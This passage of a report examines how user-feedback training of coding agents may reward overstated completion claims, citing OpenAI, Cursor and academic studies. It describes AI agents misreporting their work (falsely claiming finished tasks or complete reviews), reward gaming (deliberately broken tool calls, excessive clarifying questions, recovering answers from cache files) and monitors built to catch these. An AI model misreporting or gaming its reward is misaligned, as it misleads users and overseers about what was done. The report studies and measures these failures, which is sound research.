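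On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI measured sycophancy in samples of real responses instead of relying on whether users liked them, and found it was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Both results are good evidence that a developer can reduce flattery by measuring and penalising it. OpenAI wrote both the tests and the reward, but the second result comes from ordinary use, where a model can't do well just by learning the test questions.

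OpenAI also extended its tests to some related problems that it had left out of the April launch process. It added evaluation sets in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users, which can reveal problems that develop over a long conversation.

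OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about an October 2025 message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. The goal gave OpenAI a reason to prefer candidate models that brought people back, though it doesn't show that the company rewarded models for doing so.

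User feedback also shaped later releases. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced in March 2026 that this update to ChatGPT's most-used model "directly reflects user feedback", which could mean ratings used in training or complaints that staff read and acted on. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) described a plan in autumn 2025 to let users of Codex, the company's coding agent, label their feedback as a bug, a good result or a bad result. OpenAI was investigating reports that Codex had become less capable, so the labels were clearly useful for finding faults, but they may also have had other uses.

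### What OpenAI says about misreported work

By August 2025, OpenAI was treating false completion claims as a separate problem. It acknowledges in the GPT-5 system card that o3, an earlier reasoning model, sometimes said it had completed tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI suggests that models can learn this in reinforcement learning, because a model that tricks a fallible grader earns a high reward. This is the same mechanism as in the causal chain, but OpenAI doesn't identify user ratings as the grader, and o3 could have learned the habit from a flawed automatic check.

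To counter overstated claims of completed work, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. Some coding tasks were far too large or required network access that the agent didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the agent's tools or made them return errors, much as in the booking experiment, but with the reward reversed.

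The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive in three tests.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar situations, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. In a separate check on conversations representative of real use, an automatic monitor read the models' reasoning and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's, a smaller but still substantial drop. These figures cover many kinds of deception, including some minor ones. The monitor could also miss overstatements made without deceptive reasoning, such as those of an agent misled by its testing tool, like Copilot in the earlier bug report.

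The problem persisted a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a coding test that counts false reports of completed actions, verification, tool access and ongoing background work. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions discouraging it, so the test compares the models but doesn't estimate how often users encounter false reports.

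OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks with Astra and 19.46% with Sol. The company gives "overclaiming success" as an example, but the flags cover other faults too, so the share of tasks with false completion claims must be lower. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading users' instructions too permissively. Rewarding models for user approval could contribute to that overeagerness, but so could rewarding them for passing tests, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that separates the two effects.

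The Astra card also describes a use of feedback that doesn't reward pleasing answers. OpenAI collected de-identified conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, then tested whether the new model made any error or repeated the reported one. Those users had already noticed something wrong, so their feedback resembled a hindsight rating more than a quick thumbs-up does. A developer could build a similar test from coding sessions in which users later reported that a "finished" task wasn't finished.

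## Coding tools trained on what users accept, keep and complain about

Cursor has described its use of user reactions in more detail than OpenAI has. It has trained two kinds of model on them: Tab, which suggests the next edit while the user types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests and reports back.

### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Tab runs whenever the user types or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or simply carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

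$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can set any other threshold $t$ by giving a reward of $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection. Its actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether Tab can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

A simpler approach is to filter the model's output without retraining the model. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot used a small statistical model with 11 inputs to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained its Tab model to withhold suggestions, using a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. This method needs user reactions to the version currently in training, so Cursor released a new version and collected fresh data every one and a half to two hours.

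The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the improvement came almost entirely from dropping suggestions they would have rejected.

Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, has little room for overstatement because it doesn't describe its work and the user sees the whole suggestion before accepting it. Its reward favors making no suggestion over making one the user will probably reject. Cursor wanted that behavior for autocomplete, but Composer later learned to avoid rejection in ways that Cursor didn't want.

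### A new checkpoint every five hours

Composer does most of its reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments. In their account of its live training, Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that a model playing the user introduces errors of its own. The booking experiment has this weakness. Cursor avoids it by also training on real use, in a repeated cycle:

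1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, the version of the model then in use.
2. It converts the users' responses into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to change the model's weights and updates them.
4. It tests the updated model for significant regressions, partly on CursorBench, its private set of coding tasks.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint to users.

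The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. The reward is noisy, and training needs large batches of data. One reason is that each user supplies only one attempt at a task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that in a simulation, a developer can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. Live data never includes both an honest and an overstated report of the same work, so training can pick up a difference between them only from averages over many different tasks.

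Cursor used A/B tests to improve Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting that chooses a model for the user. It reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give the original rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The rise in surviving edits is encouraging because a surviving edit is better evidence of good work than a click. But Composer could also raise that figure by attempting fewer risky edits, and complaints could fall either because it made fewer mistakes or because users noticed fewer of them in time. Neither measure shows whether Composer reported its work accurately.

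The measures may also overlap with the reward, in which case they would improve even if Composer was just exploiting the reward and not doing better work. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output. He declined to describe the reward signal used in Composer's main training.

User preference also affects which checkpoint Cursor chooses. In a talk published as AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes A/B tests of whether users prefer one checkpoint to another. He says Cursor also sorts thumbs ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, then works on those weaknesses in later versions. This use of ratings is safer because staff are looking for complaints, so a mistaken thumbs-up does little harm.

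### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer calls tools to read files, run commands and do other tasks, and it sometimes writes an invalid call that the tool can't process. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to write them deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

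Suppose a success earns 0.75 and a failure −0.25, as in Tab's example. Discarding examples with broken calls has the same effect as giving them a reward of zero, so a broken call has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 25%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −0.25, a real attempt is better at any chance of success above zero.

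In the second, subtler exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions would have been useful, because users' requests are often ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged excessive questioning, and without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate in its monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, but it hasn't published the new function.

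In both cases, Composer learned to keep likely failures out of the data that produced its rewards, but it didn't claim to have done work it hadn't done. An overstated report can have the same effect, because a user who believes the work is finished may not complain until after Cursor has recorded a favourable reaction. The booking assistant learned both tactics, sometimes inventing a booking and sometimes asking for more details. Cursor has reported only the avoidance, so the claim that the same pressure would make Composer overstate its work is an inference.

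An overstated report would also be harder for Cursor to find than broken calls and missing edits, which show up in simple counts.

### Are real users hard to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a loophole. But they argue that the model is less likely to get away with cheating, because real users are trying to get something done and won't put up with it, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Each attempt is effectively a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

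The exploits they describe only partly support this argument. Cursor credits monitoring, not user complaints, with exposing the exploit involving clarifying questions. It has also caught cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task where the agent had to rebuild deleted code and instead recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another where it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct a library. Cursor found both with AI monitoring tools. An exploit can serve as a bug report in a simulation or in live use, provided someone is looking for it.

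Users provide an independent check on faults they notice quickly. If Composer says a program works and it crashes on the first run, the user will probably paste the error into the next message, and training can penalise the false claim. But most users respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, and many faults take longer to appear, such as the wrong total in the invoicing case, which wasn't noticed for two days.

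Feedback that arrives later is hard to fit into such a fast cycle. Cursor could release nine newer checkpoints in two days, so the programmer's complaint would concern a model no longer in use. Cursor could still train on it, but Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Frequent releases therefore keep the data fresh but favour early reactions. In the earlier worked example, the outcome depended on the share of users who checked before rating, and a one-hour window leaves many users too little time to check.

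Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but a reward based on early reactions captures what users want only if those reactions reflect the finished work.

### Accepted edits and kept edits

Cursor's two accounts involve rewards that depend to different degrees on the user's first impression. Tab learns from whether users accept a suggestion when they see it. For agents, Cursor also tracks the Keep Rate, which measures how many edits remain in the code. Heule and Katz explain that this shows when users had to adjust the code by hand or ask the agent to fix it.

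Whether users keep an edit is usually a better signal than whether they first accept it, because they can find faults when they use the code as well as when they first read it. An overstated report can still influence whether they keep the edit. A programmer who reads "All tests pass" has less reason to run the tests, so a fault can stay hidden and the edit stays in place. If the agent instead reports that two files are untested, the same programmer may test them at once, find the fault and change the code. The honest agent then loses its reward sooner than the overstating agent, even though both did the same work.

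Invented figures can illustrate how much the timing matters. Suppose two groups of users receive the same faulty fix, one with an overstated report and the other with an honest one.

| Share of users who | Overstated report | Honest report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept the edit | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| still have it after an hour | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| still have it after a day | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
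| still have it after a month | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

After an hour, the kept edit favours the overstated report more strongly than the acceptance click did, but after a month most of the overstated report's advantage is gone. Real users may behave differently, but developers shouldn't assume that any delay makes the signal more reliable. Cursor hasn't published the intervals at which it measures the Keep Rate, which Heule and Katz present as a measure for A/B tests. Cursor also hasn't disclosed whether Composer's training reward depends on edits surviving or, if it does, how long they must survive.

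The Keep Rate also doesn't count work that the agent never did. If the agent repairs two files but claims to have repaired three, and the user keeps both edits, the Keep Rate is 100% even though the report was false. Users also sometimes remove correct edits for reasons unrelated to quality, such as dropping the feature.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a newer model for Copilot's autocomplete had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Longer suggestions could explain some of the gap, because the acceptance rate is based on suggestions and the second figure on characters. Neither figure shows how often users later removed code they had accepted.

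### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours and return to the user less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a complete result instead of a single edit. This is plausible when the result is easy to try. Someone who asked for a login page can test it by logging in, without relying much on the agent's report.

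For other work, longer tasks could make the user depend more on the agent's report. A user who has been away for three hours hasn't watched the commands run and has much more code to read. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, reports that the median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. A programmer might review ten lines before accepting them, but is more likely to skim 181 and trust the summary.

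Cassano also says that the longer the work gets, the harder it is to assign credit to the right steps, because the reward is like a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. If an agent does three hours of good work and then falsely reports that it tested everything, a reward for the whole session reinforces the false report too. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its update cycle again as tasks grow, which would leave more time for late complaints.

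Cursor has since moved further towards long tasks. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it, and it now trains the Grok models jointly with SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, reinforcement learning for that model concentrated on problems that take many hours, and the model is better at verifying its own work.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* mentions training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. Neither it nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* mentions a reward based on users' reactions, so it is unclear whether Cursor has continued live training with Grok. A model can learn to write overstated reports by imitating recorded sessions that contain them, even if nobody rewarded those reports.

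### Rewards for communication

A separate reward for accurate reporting could offset these problems. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a main reward for code that is correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. Cursor adds smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of tools. It sometimes adds another reward when monitoring reveals a new bad habit, such as when Composer began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. None of these rewards explicitly covers whether the agent's final message matches the record of its work, though the communication reward, which Cursor doesn't define, might.

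Composer can write itself a to-do list, and Cursor penalises it for leaving items unfinished. If Cursor checks the work itself, the penalty discourages Composer from stopping early. If Cursor checks only whether items are ticked off, Composer can avoid the penalty by ticking an item it never did, which would be a small overstated claim of completion. Cursor hasn't explained which check it uses.

Another penalty, on length, could work against honest reports. It is

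$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $k$ and $q$ control the shape of the curve and $x$ is a weighted total of the agent's effort, including its thinking, tool calls and final message. The cost of one more unit of effort is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which is highest on short tasks. Cursor wants the agent to be quick with easy requests and take longer over hard ones. In the invoicing case, running the two remaining sets of tests would have added to $x$, and so would a sentence admitting that the agent hadn't run them. "All tests pass" is the cheapest ending. The effect may be tiny beside the reward for correct code, but that reward is the same whatever the agent writes about its tests.

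For Composer 2.5, Cursor introduced a more precise way to correct a single message. It inserts a short hint where the agent went wrong, measures how the hint changes the model's next-word probabilities, and trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. Cursor used this method on both coding style and communication, and says it might correct a confusing explanation, for example. The method could also be applied to an unsupported claim of success, though Cursor doesn't report trying this.

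### What other companies document

Most companies publish much less than Cursor about how they use user feedback in training. Their privacy terms cover what they may do with the data, but rarely specify whether the company would use an accepted edit as a reward signal, as an example for the model to imitate, or to build a test.

On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on interaction data from individual Copilot accounts whose users had not opted out. The data can include thumbs ratings and outputs that users accepted or modified. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported higher acceptance rates as one benefit, so acceptance is both possible training data and a measure of success. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes accounts provided by organisations. Programmers with those accounts may be more likely to have colleagues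 who review their code. If so, the policy leaves out some of the users whose reactions are best informed.

OpenAI may train on the content of individual users' Codex tasks unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Users who have opted out can still send a thumbs rating. OpenAI doesn't specify there whether it uses ratings of Codex tasks as rewards.

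Anthropic's training rules differ by account type and feedback channel. Anthropic trains on Claude Code sessions from consumer accounts when the user has left the model-improvement setting on. It doesn't train on commercial customers' sessions by default, but Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception if the customer reports feedback, for instance with the thumbs button. Anthropic can't train on answers to Claude Code's satisfaction question, which stores only the rating. It receives the transcript only if the user agrees to a separate request, and it can't train on that copy either. In August 2025, Anthropic promised not to train generative models on feedback transcripts sent from Claude Code, but it now states only that it may use such feedback to improve its products and services.

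| Company | Documented or permitted for training | Documented as a product measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | accepted and rejected Tab suggestions; reactions to Composer's work | Keep Rate; dissatisfied follow-ups |
| GitHub | accepted or modified outputs and thumbs ratings from individual accounts | acceptance rate; retained characters |
| OpenAI | content of individuals' Codex tasks | reactions in ChatGPT A/B tests |
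| Anthropic | consumer sessions with the setting on; commercial sessions reported as feedback | Claude Code satisfaction question; accepted lines and suggestions |

Two smaller companies say they link user behaviour to training more directly. Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, reports that Augment, a maker of coding tools, trained its autocomplete model on how developers naturally work in their editors. He estimates that this helped as much as doubling the model's size and using ten times more fine-tuning data. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, writes that feedback from production "directly drives iterations on the training runs" of a specialised model. To calculate the reward, Cognition converts a measure taken over many users into a score for each output.

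Neither account concerns an agent's reports of finished work. Of these companies, Cursor is the clearest documented case of one using users' reactions to reward a general coding agent. The others' terms permit training on some of the same data, but permission to use thumbs ratings isn't evidence that a company rewards its agent for earning them.

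## Recorded coding sessions: overstated reports and users' reactions

Companies that make coding agents could compare what the agents reported with how users reacted, but don't appear to have published such a comparison. Outside researchers rely on sessions that programmers have made public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 of these sessions from more than 700 code repositories. The programmers had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents and links them to the code that went into the project. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

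The logs contain both the agent's report and a record of its work, so a researcher can check a claim and then read the user's reply. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, so a signal based on the user's next message would include plenty of negative feedback. But Baumann and colleagues also found that users typically discovered errors only when they actively inspected the agent's output.

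### Complaints about false reports

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what users objected to in 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory, another tool that exports chat histories. A language model read each session and picked out 29,896 episodes in which the user corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

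In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the user wanted (26.95%) were more common. In one episode, a user asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was finished and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The user then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column.

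The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false reports. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes involving false reports rose, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so complaints about false reports may not have become more frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages and the share rose from 20% to 27% (invented figures), complaints about false reports would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.6 per 100 messages.

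The mix of tools also changed, with command-line sessions concentrated in the later months. False reports made up 26.66% of command-line episodes and 20.36% of code editor episodes. A shift from editor episodes alone to an even mix would raise the overall share by about 3 percentage points, even if the share within each setting stayed the same. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share trended upward in both, but neither trend was statistically significant. The data therefore don't establish that agents became more likely to misreport their work.

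Command-line users complained less often, about 5 times per 100 messages compared with 13 for editor users. Multiplying each rate by the share of complaints that were about false reports suggests that command-line users complained about false reports roughly half as often per message. Their agents may have reported more accurately, or the users may have watched the work less closely, and an approval signal would look better in either case.

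### How often reports contain false claims

Yang and colleagues also checked reports whether or not anyone had disputed them. They randomly chose 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each session that had a suitable one, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained two or more.

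This figure includes wrong counts and mistaken explanations, so the share of reports that overstated success is probably lower. But the researchers didn't count claims they couldn't settle, and programmers who abandoned their work may have left no log. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all SWE-chat sessions.

Baumann and colleagues cite a far lower figure from the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Transluce was looking for misaligned behaviour, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim about the work. Both used the same collection of sessions, so these different thresholds probably explain most of the gap.

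To study the kinds of false claim, Yang and colleagues took complaints that Tang and colleagues had identified and kept cases where the agent admitted or corrected the mistake after the user challenged it. They could classify 339 claims, some of which fell into more than one category.

| Kind of false claim | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raised a default search limit and promised that all findings would appear, but the search page still requested only 100. |
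| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed a missing message on the tool's trial mode, but the user had seen the message in that mode. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed. |

When the agent overstated its success, it had most often missed a required part of the job (110 claims). In 71 claims, it promised behaviour that failed under a condition the promise covered. In another 56, it treated a partial step or a limited check as proof that the whole thing worked.

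The agent that reported "Done" after passing 225 tests and uploading its work to the wrong repository belongs to the largest group. The user questioned the report because the original pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, but the pull request didn't change. The agent eventually found that the pull request used a branch in the contributor's copy of the project, uploaded the changes there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

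In another case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed its health check, but the check had run on an older version. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. Because the service appeared healthy, its owner had little reason to look further, unlike the user in the first case, who could see the problem on the pull request page. An automatic grader that relied on the passing tests or the health check would have missed the problem in both cases.

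### What happens when users catch a false claim

The follow-up took an average of 4.3 user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). In the slowest tenth of cases, it took more than 32 minutes. These times include the agent's responses and commands but not the user's own reading and testing, so they understate how long the user spent.

Yang and colleagues had a language model label the emotion in 849 user messages from these cases, then reviewed the labels. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of the messages, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other SWE-chat sessions. The researchers didn't match the two groups by how well the work was going, so part of the difference may come from the broken software itself.

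An approval signal can therefore penalize an overstated claim when the user catches it. Cursor's count of dissatisfied follow-ups, for instance, would probably include many of the messages that challenge such claims. The published counts imply that users sounded dissatisfied in 139 of the 188 messages that first challenged a claim, or 74%. A measure based on tone might miss the rest, because a user can challenge a false count with a plain question. One user asked how the number of pending tasks had suddenly gone from 6 to 14.

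Scoring each response by the tone of the user's next message would penalise honest corrections along with failed repairs. After the first challenge, users still expressed dissatisfaction in 30.71% of their messages, and by then the agent may have admitted the mistake and started repairing it.

### Claims that nobody challenged

Tang and colleagues could study only problems that users mentioned. Yang and colleagues measured follow-up and dissatisfaction in a more selective set of cases, where the agent also had to admit or correct the error. Neither set shows how users react to a false claim they believe.

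A rough comparison suggests that many false claims go unchallenged. Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 complaints about false reports. If all of these came from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, at most 21% of those sessions contained such a complaint. Yet 37% of the reports in the random sample contained an unfaithful claim, and because a session can include many reports, the share of sessions with such a claim may be higher. The two samples come from different releases of the dataset, and users may have noticed minor errors without mentioning them.

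The measured rates of dissatisfaction allow a version of the earlier worked example that relies less on invented numbers. Suppose users sound dissatisfied 74% of the time when they catch an overstated report and 18% of the time, the ordinary rate, when they don't. If they catch a share $n$ of these reports, the average rate of dissatisfaction is

$$0.74n + 0.18(1-n) = 0.18 + 0.56n.$$

If honest reports of unfinished work drew dissatisfied replies 40% of the time (an invented figure), overstated reports would draw them less often whenever users caught fewer than about 39% of the overstated claims. Nobody has measured either rate in real coding sessions.

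Researchers could begin with existing data. Yang and colleagues identified false claims in 162 of 435 reports and none in the other 273, and SWE-chat includes what users wrote next and which code they kept. Their paper doesn't compare users' reactions to the two groups. Such a comparison would have to account for the quality of the work, since agents probably make more false claims when the task has gone badly.

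It also matters which user reaction is measured. *SWE-chat* shows that the share of code users keep is a poor substitute for checking the work. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything, compared with 55.9% where the user and agent both contributed. But the changes from the first group introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate in the second. Baumann and colleagues note that users may have kept more code in the first group because it suited them better or because they examined it less.

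A better measure might distinguish "I tried it and it works" from "thanks". *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes Agent Arena, which randomly varies the components of agents in live sessions and records users' explicit confirmation that a task succeeded separately from praise and complaints. Checking the agents' reports in such sessions against records of their work would provide the missing evidence.

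### Studies that come close

No published study appears to link real users' ratings or acceptance of coding work to whether the agent's report was true. The closest evidence concerns agents that operate websites. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models played users with different backgrounds and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 when the agent finished. The paper examined 205 runs in which the agent did worse on a task than it had with the original instructions, excluding runs where it correctly stopped at the user's request. Satisfaction averaged 3.47 when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it didn't. The simulated users judged the task done in 55% of the runs with misreports and 41% of the runs without them.

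This fits the idea that false reports earn more approval, but the difference is modest, and the agents weren't randomly assigned to misreport, so those that did may have come closer to finishing. In the benchmark, the simulated users thought 56% of 800 failed website tasks were done at delivery, but only 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. Li and colleagues caution that simulated ratings can't replace feedback from real people.

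In a study with human subjects, Bodhwani and colleagues compared people's satisfaction with whether customer-service agents had succeeded, but not with whether the agents had described their work accurately. Pull requests show whether people accepted an agent's work, but comparing acceptance of accurately and inaccurately described pull requests would partly mean comparing different agents. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, GitHub's Copilot wrote about 12% of the pull requests but 58% of those whose descriptions clearly didn't match the code.

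### A detector for false claims

Large studies of users' reactions would need a quicker way to check reports than reading every log by hand. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to identify the claims in a report and compare them with the work record. Its instructions draw on the categories of false claim the researchers had found. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

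The evaluation covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published rates imply that 484 of these claims, about one in five, were unfaithful.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |

The paper summarises these results with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%. In one report, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll", although users had to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector caught the discrepancy and the simple request didn't.

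Some of its false alarms occurred because it was too strict. In one case, it rejected an agent's claim that an installation had generated a particular file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim, since that installation normally creates the file.

The test excluded claims that the researchers couldn't confirm or refute, which are likely to be among the hardest. The researchers who designed the detector also made the labels, so both may contain the same mistakes. All the sessions came from public projects, where the work record may be more complete than in a company's private systems. The detector still seems accurate enough to help researchers compare users' reactions to true and false reports, provided they check a sample by hand. Using it as a reward would be riskier, because a model could learn to make false claims that the detector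 misses.

### Why agents overstate their work

As one explanation for the changing mix of complaints, Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and answers that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. They can't test this with their logs, and they couldn't determine even an immediate cause for about half of the false reports.

Rewards other than user approval could also encourage such answers. In its account of o3, for example, OpenAI blames graders that a model could fool, but doesn't say that they were users. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from an automatic judge without making the predictions more accurate.

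Software tests could also contribute to overstated reports, even though they don't check the report, if one reward for the whole session also reinforces the closing message. If most training tasks are easy enough for the agent to finish, "done" is nearly always true, and the agent can learn to end with it whether or not it has finished. The difference between this habit and accurate reporting appears only on harder tasks. This would be an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns something that matches the intended goal during training but differs from it later.

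Imitation is another plausible cause. Programmers usually write change summaries after they finish, and rarely publish a careful account of work they abandoned. A model trained on such text might write a confident summary because records of coding work normally end with one. None of these studies tested this explanation.

Some overstated reports are mistakes. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository seems to have misunderstood where the pull request was, and its tests had passed. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.5 produced several versions of an agent and then described improvements from the fourth, although the benchmark had selected the third for delivery. A developer could train an agent to check such details without changing how much it values approval.

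### Overstatement without a user

Two benchmarks help narrow the possibilities because no user rates or accepts the work during the test. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five long review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task had 100 to 519 documents, all of which fitted within the models' input limits. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

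The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They misled the user in 80.4% of those runs, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unread files. The balance between these two behaviors varied considerably across models.

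| Incomplete runs by | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| all 12 models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Only the last column contains overstated completion claims. Grok-4.6 would look much more honest than Claude Opus 5 if judged by that column alone, although Grok-4.6 admitted the gap less often.

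The false claims also hid worse reviews. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but they told the reader that the review was incomplete.

Getting agents to do more of the work helped only partly. A second experiment tested six models with subagents (additional agents that take on parts of the job) either required or prohibited. Requiring them reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading ones from about 276 to 183. But the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%. Rewarding only correct work has a similar limitation.

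OpenAI's practice of rewarding models for admitting they couldn't finish seems to have had limited effect on these reviews. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI introduced that training, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Unlike the tasks in that training, the reviews were feasible but tedious. The reviews' designers had also adjusted them until models reliably misled the user, so the rates don't apply to ordinary coding work.

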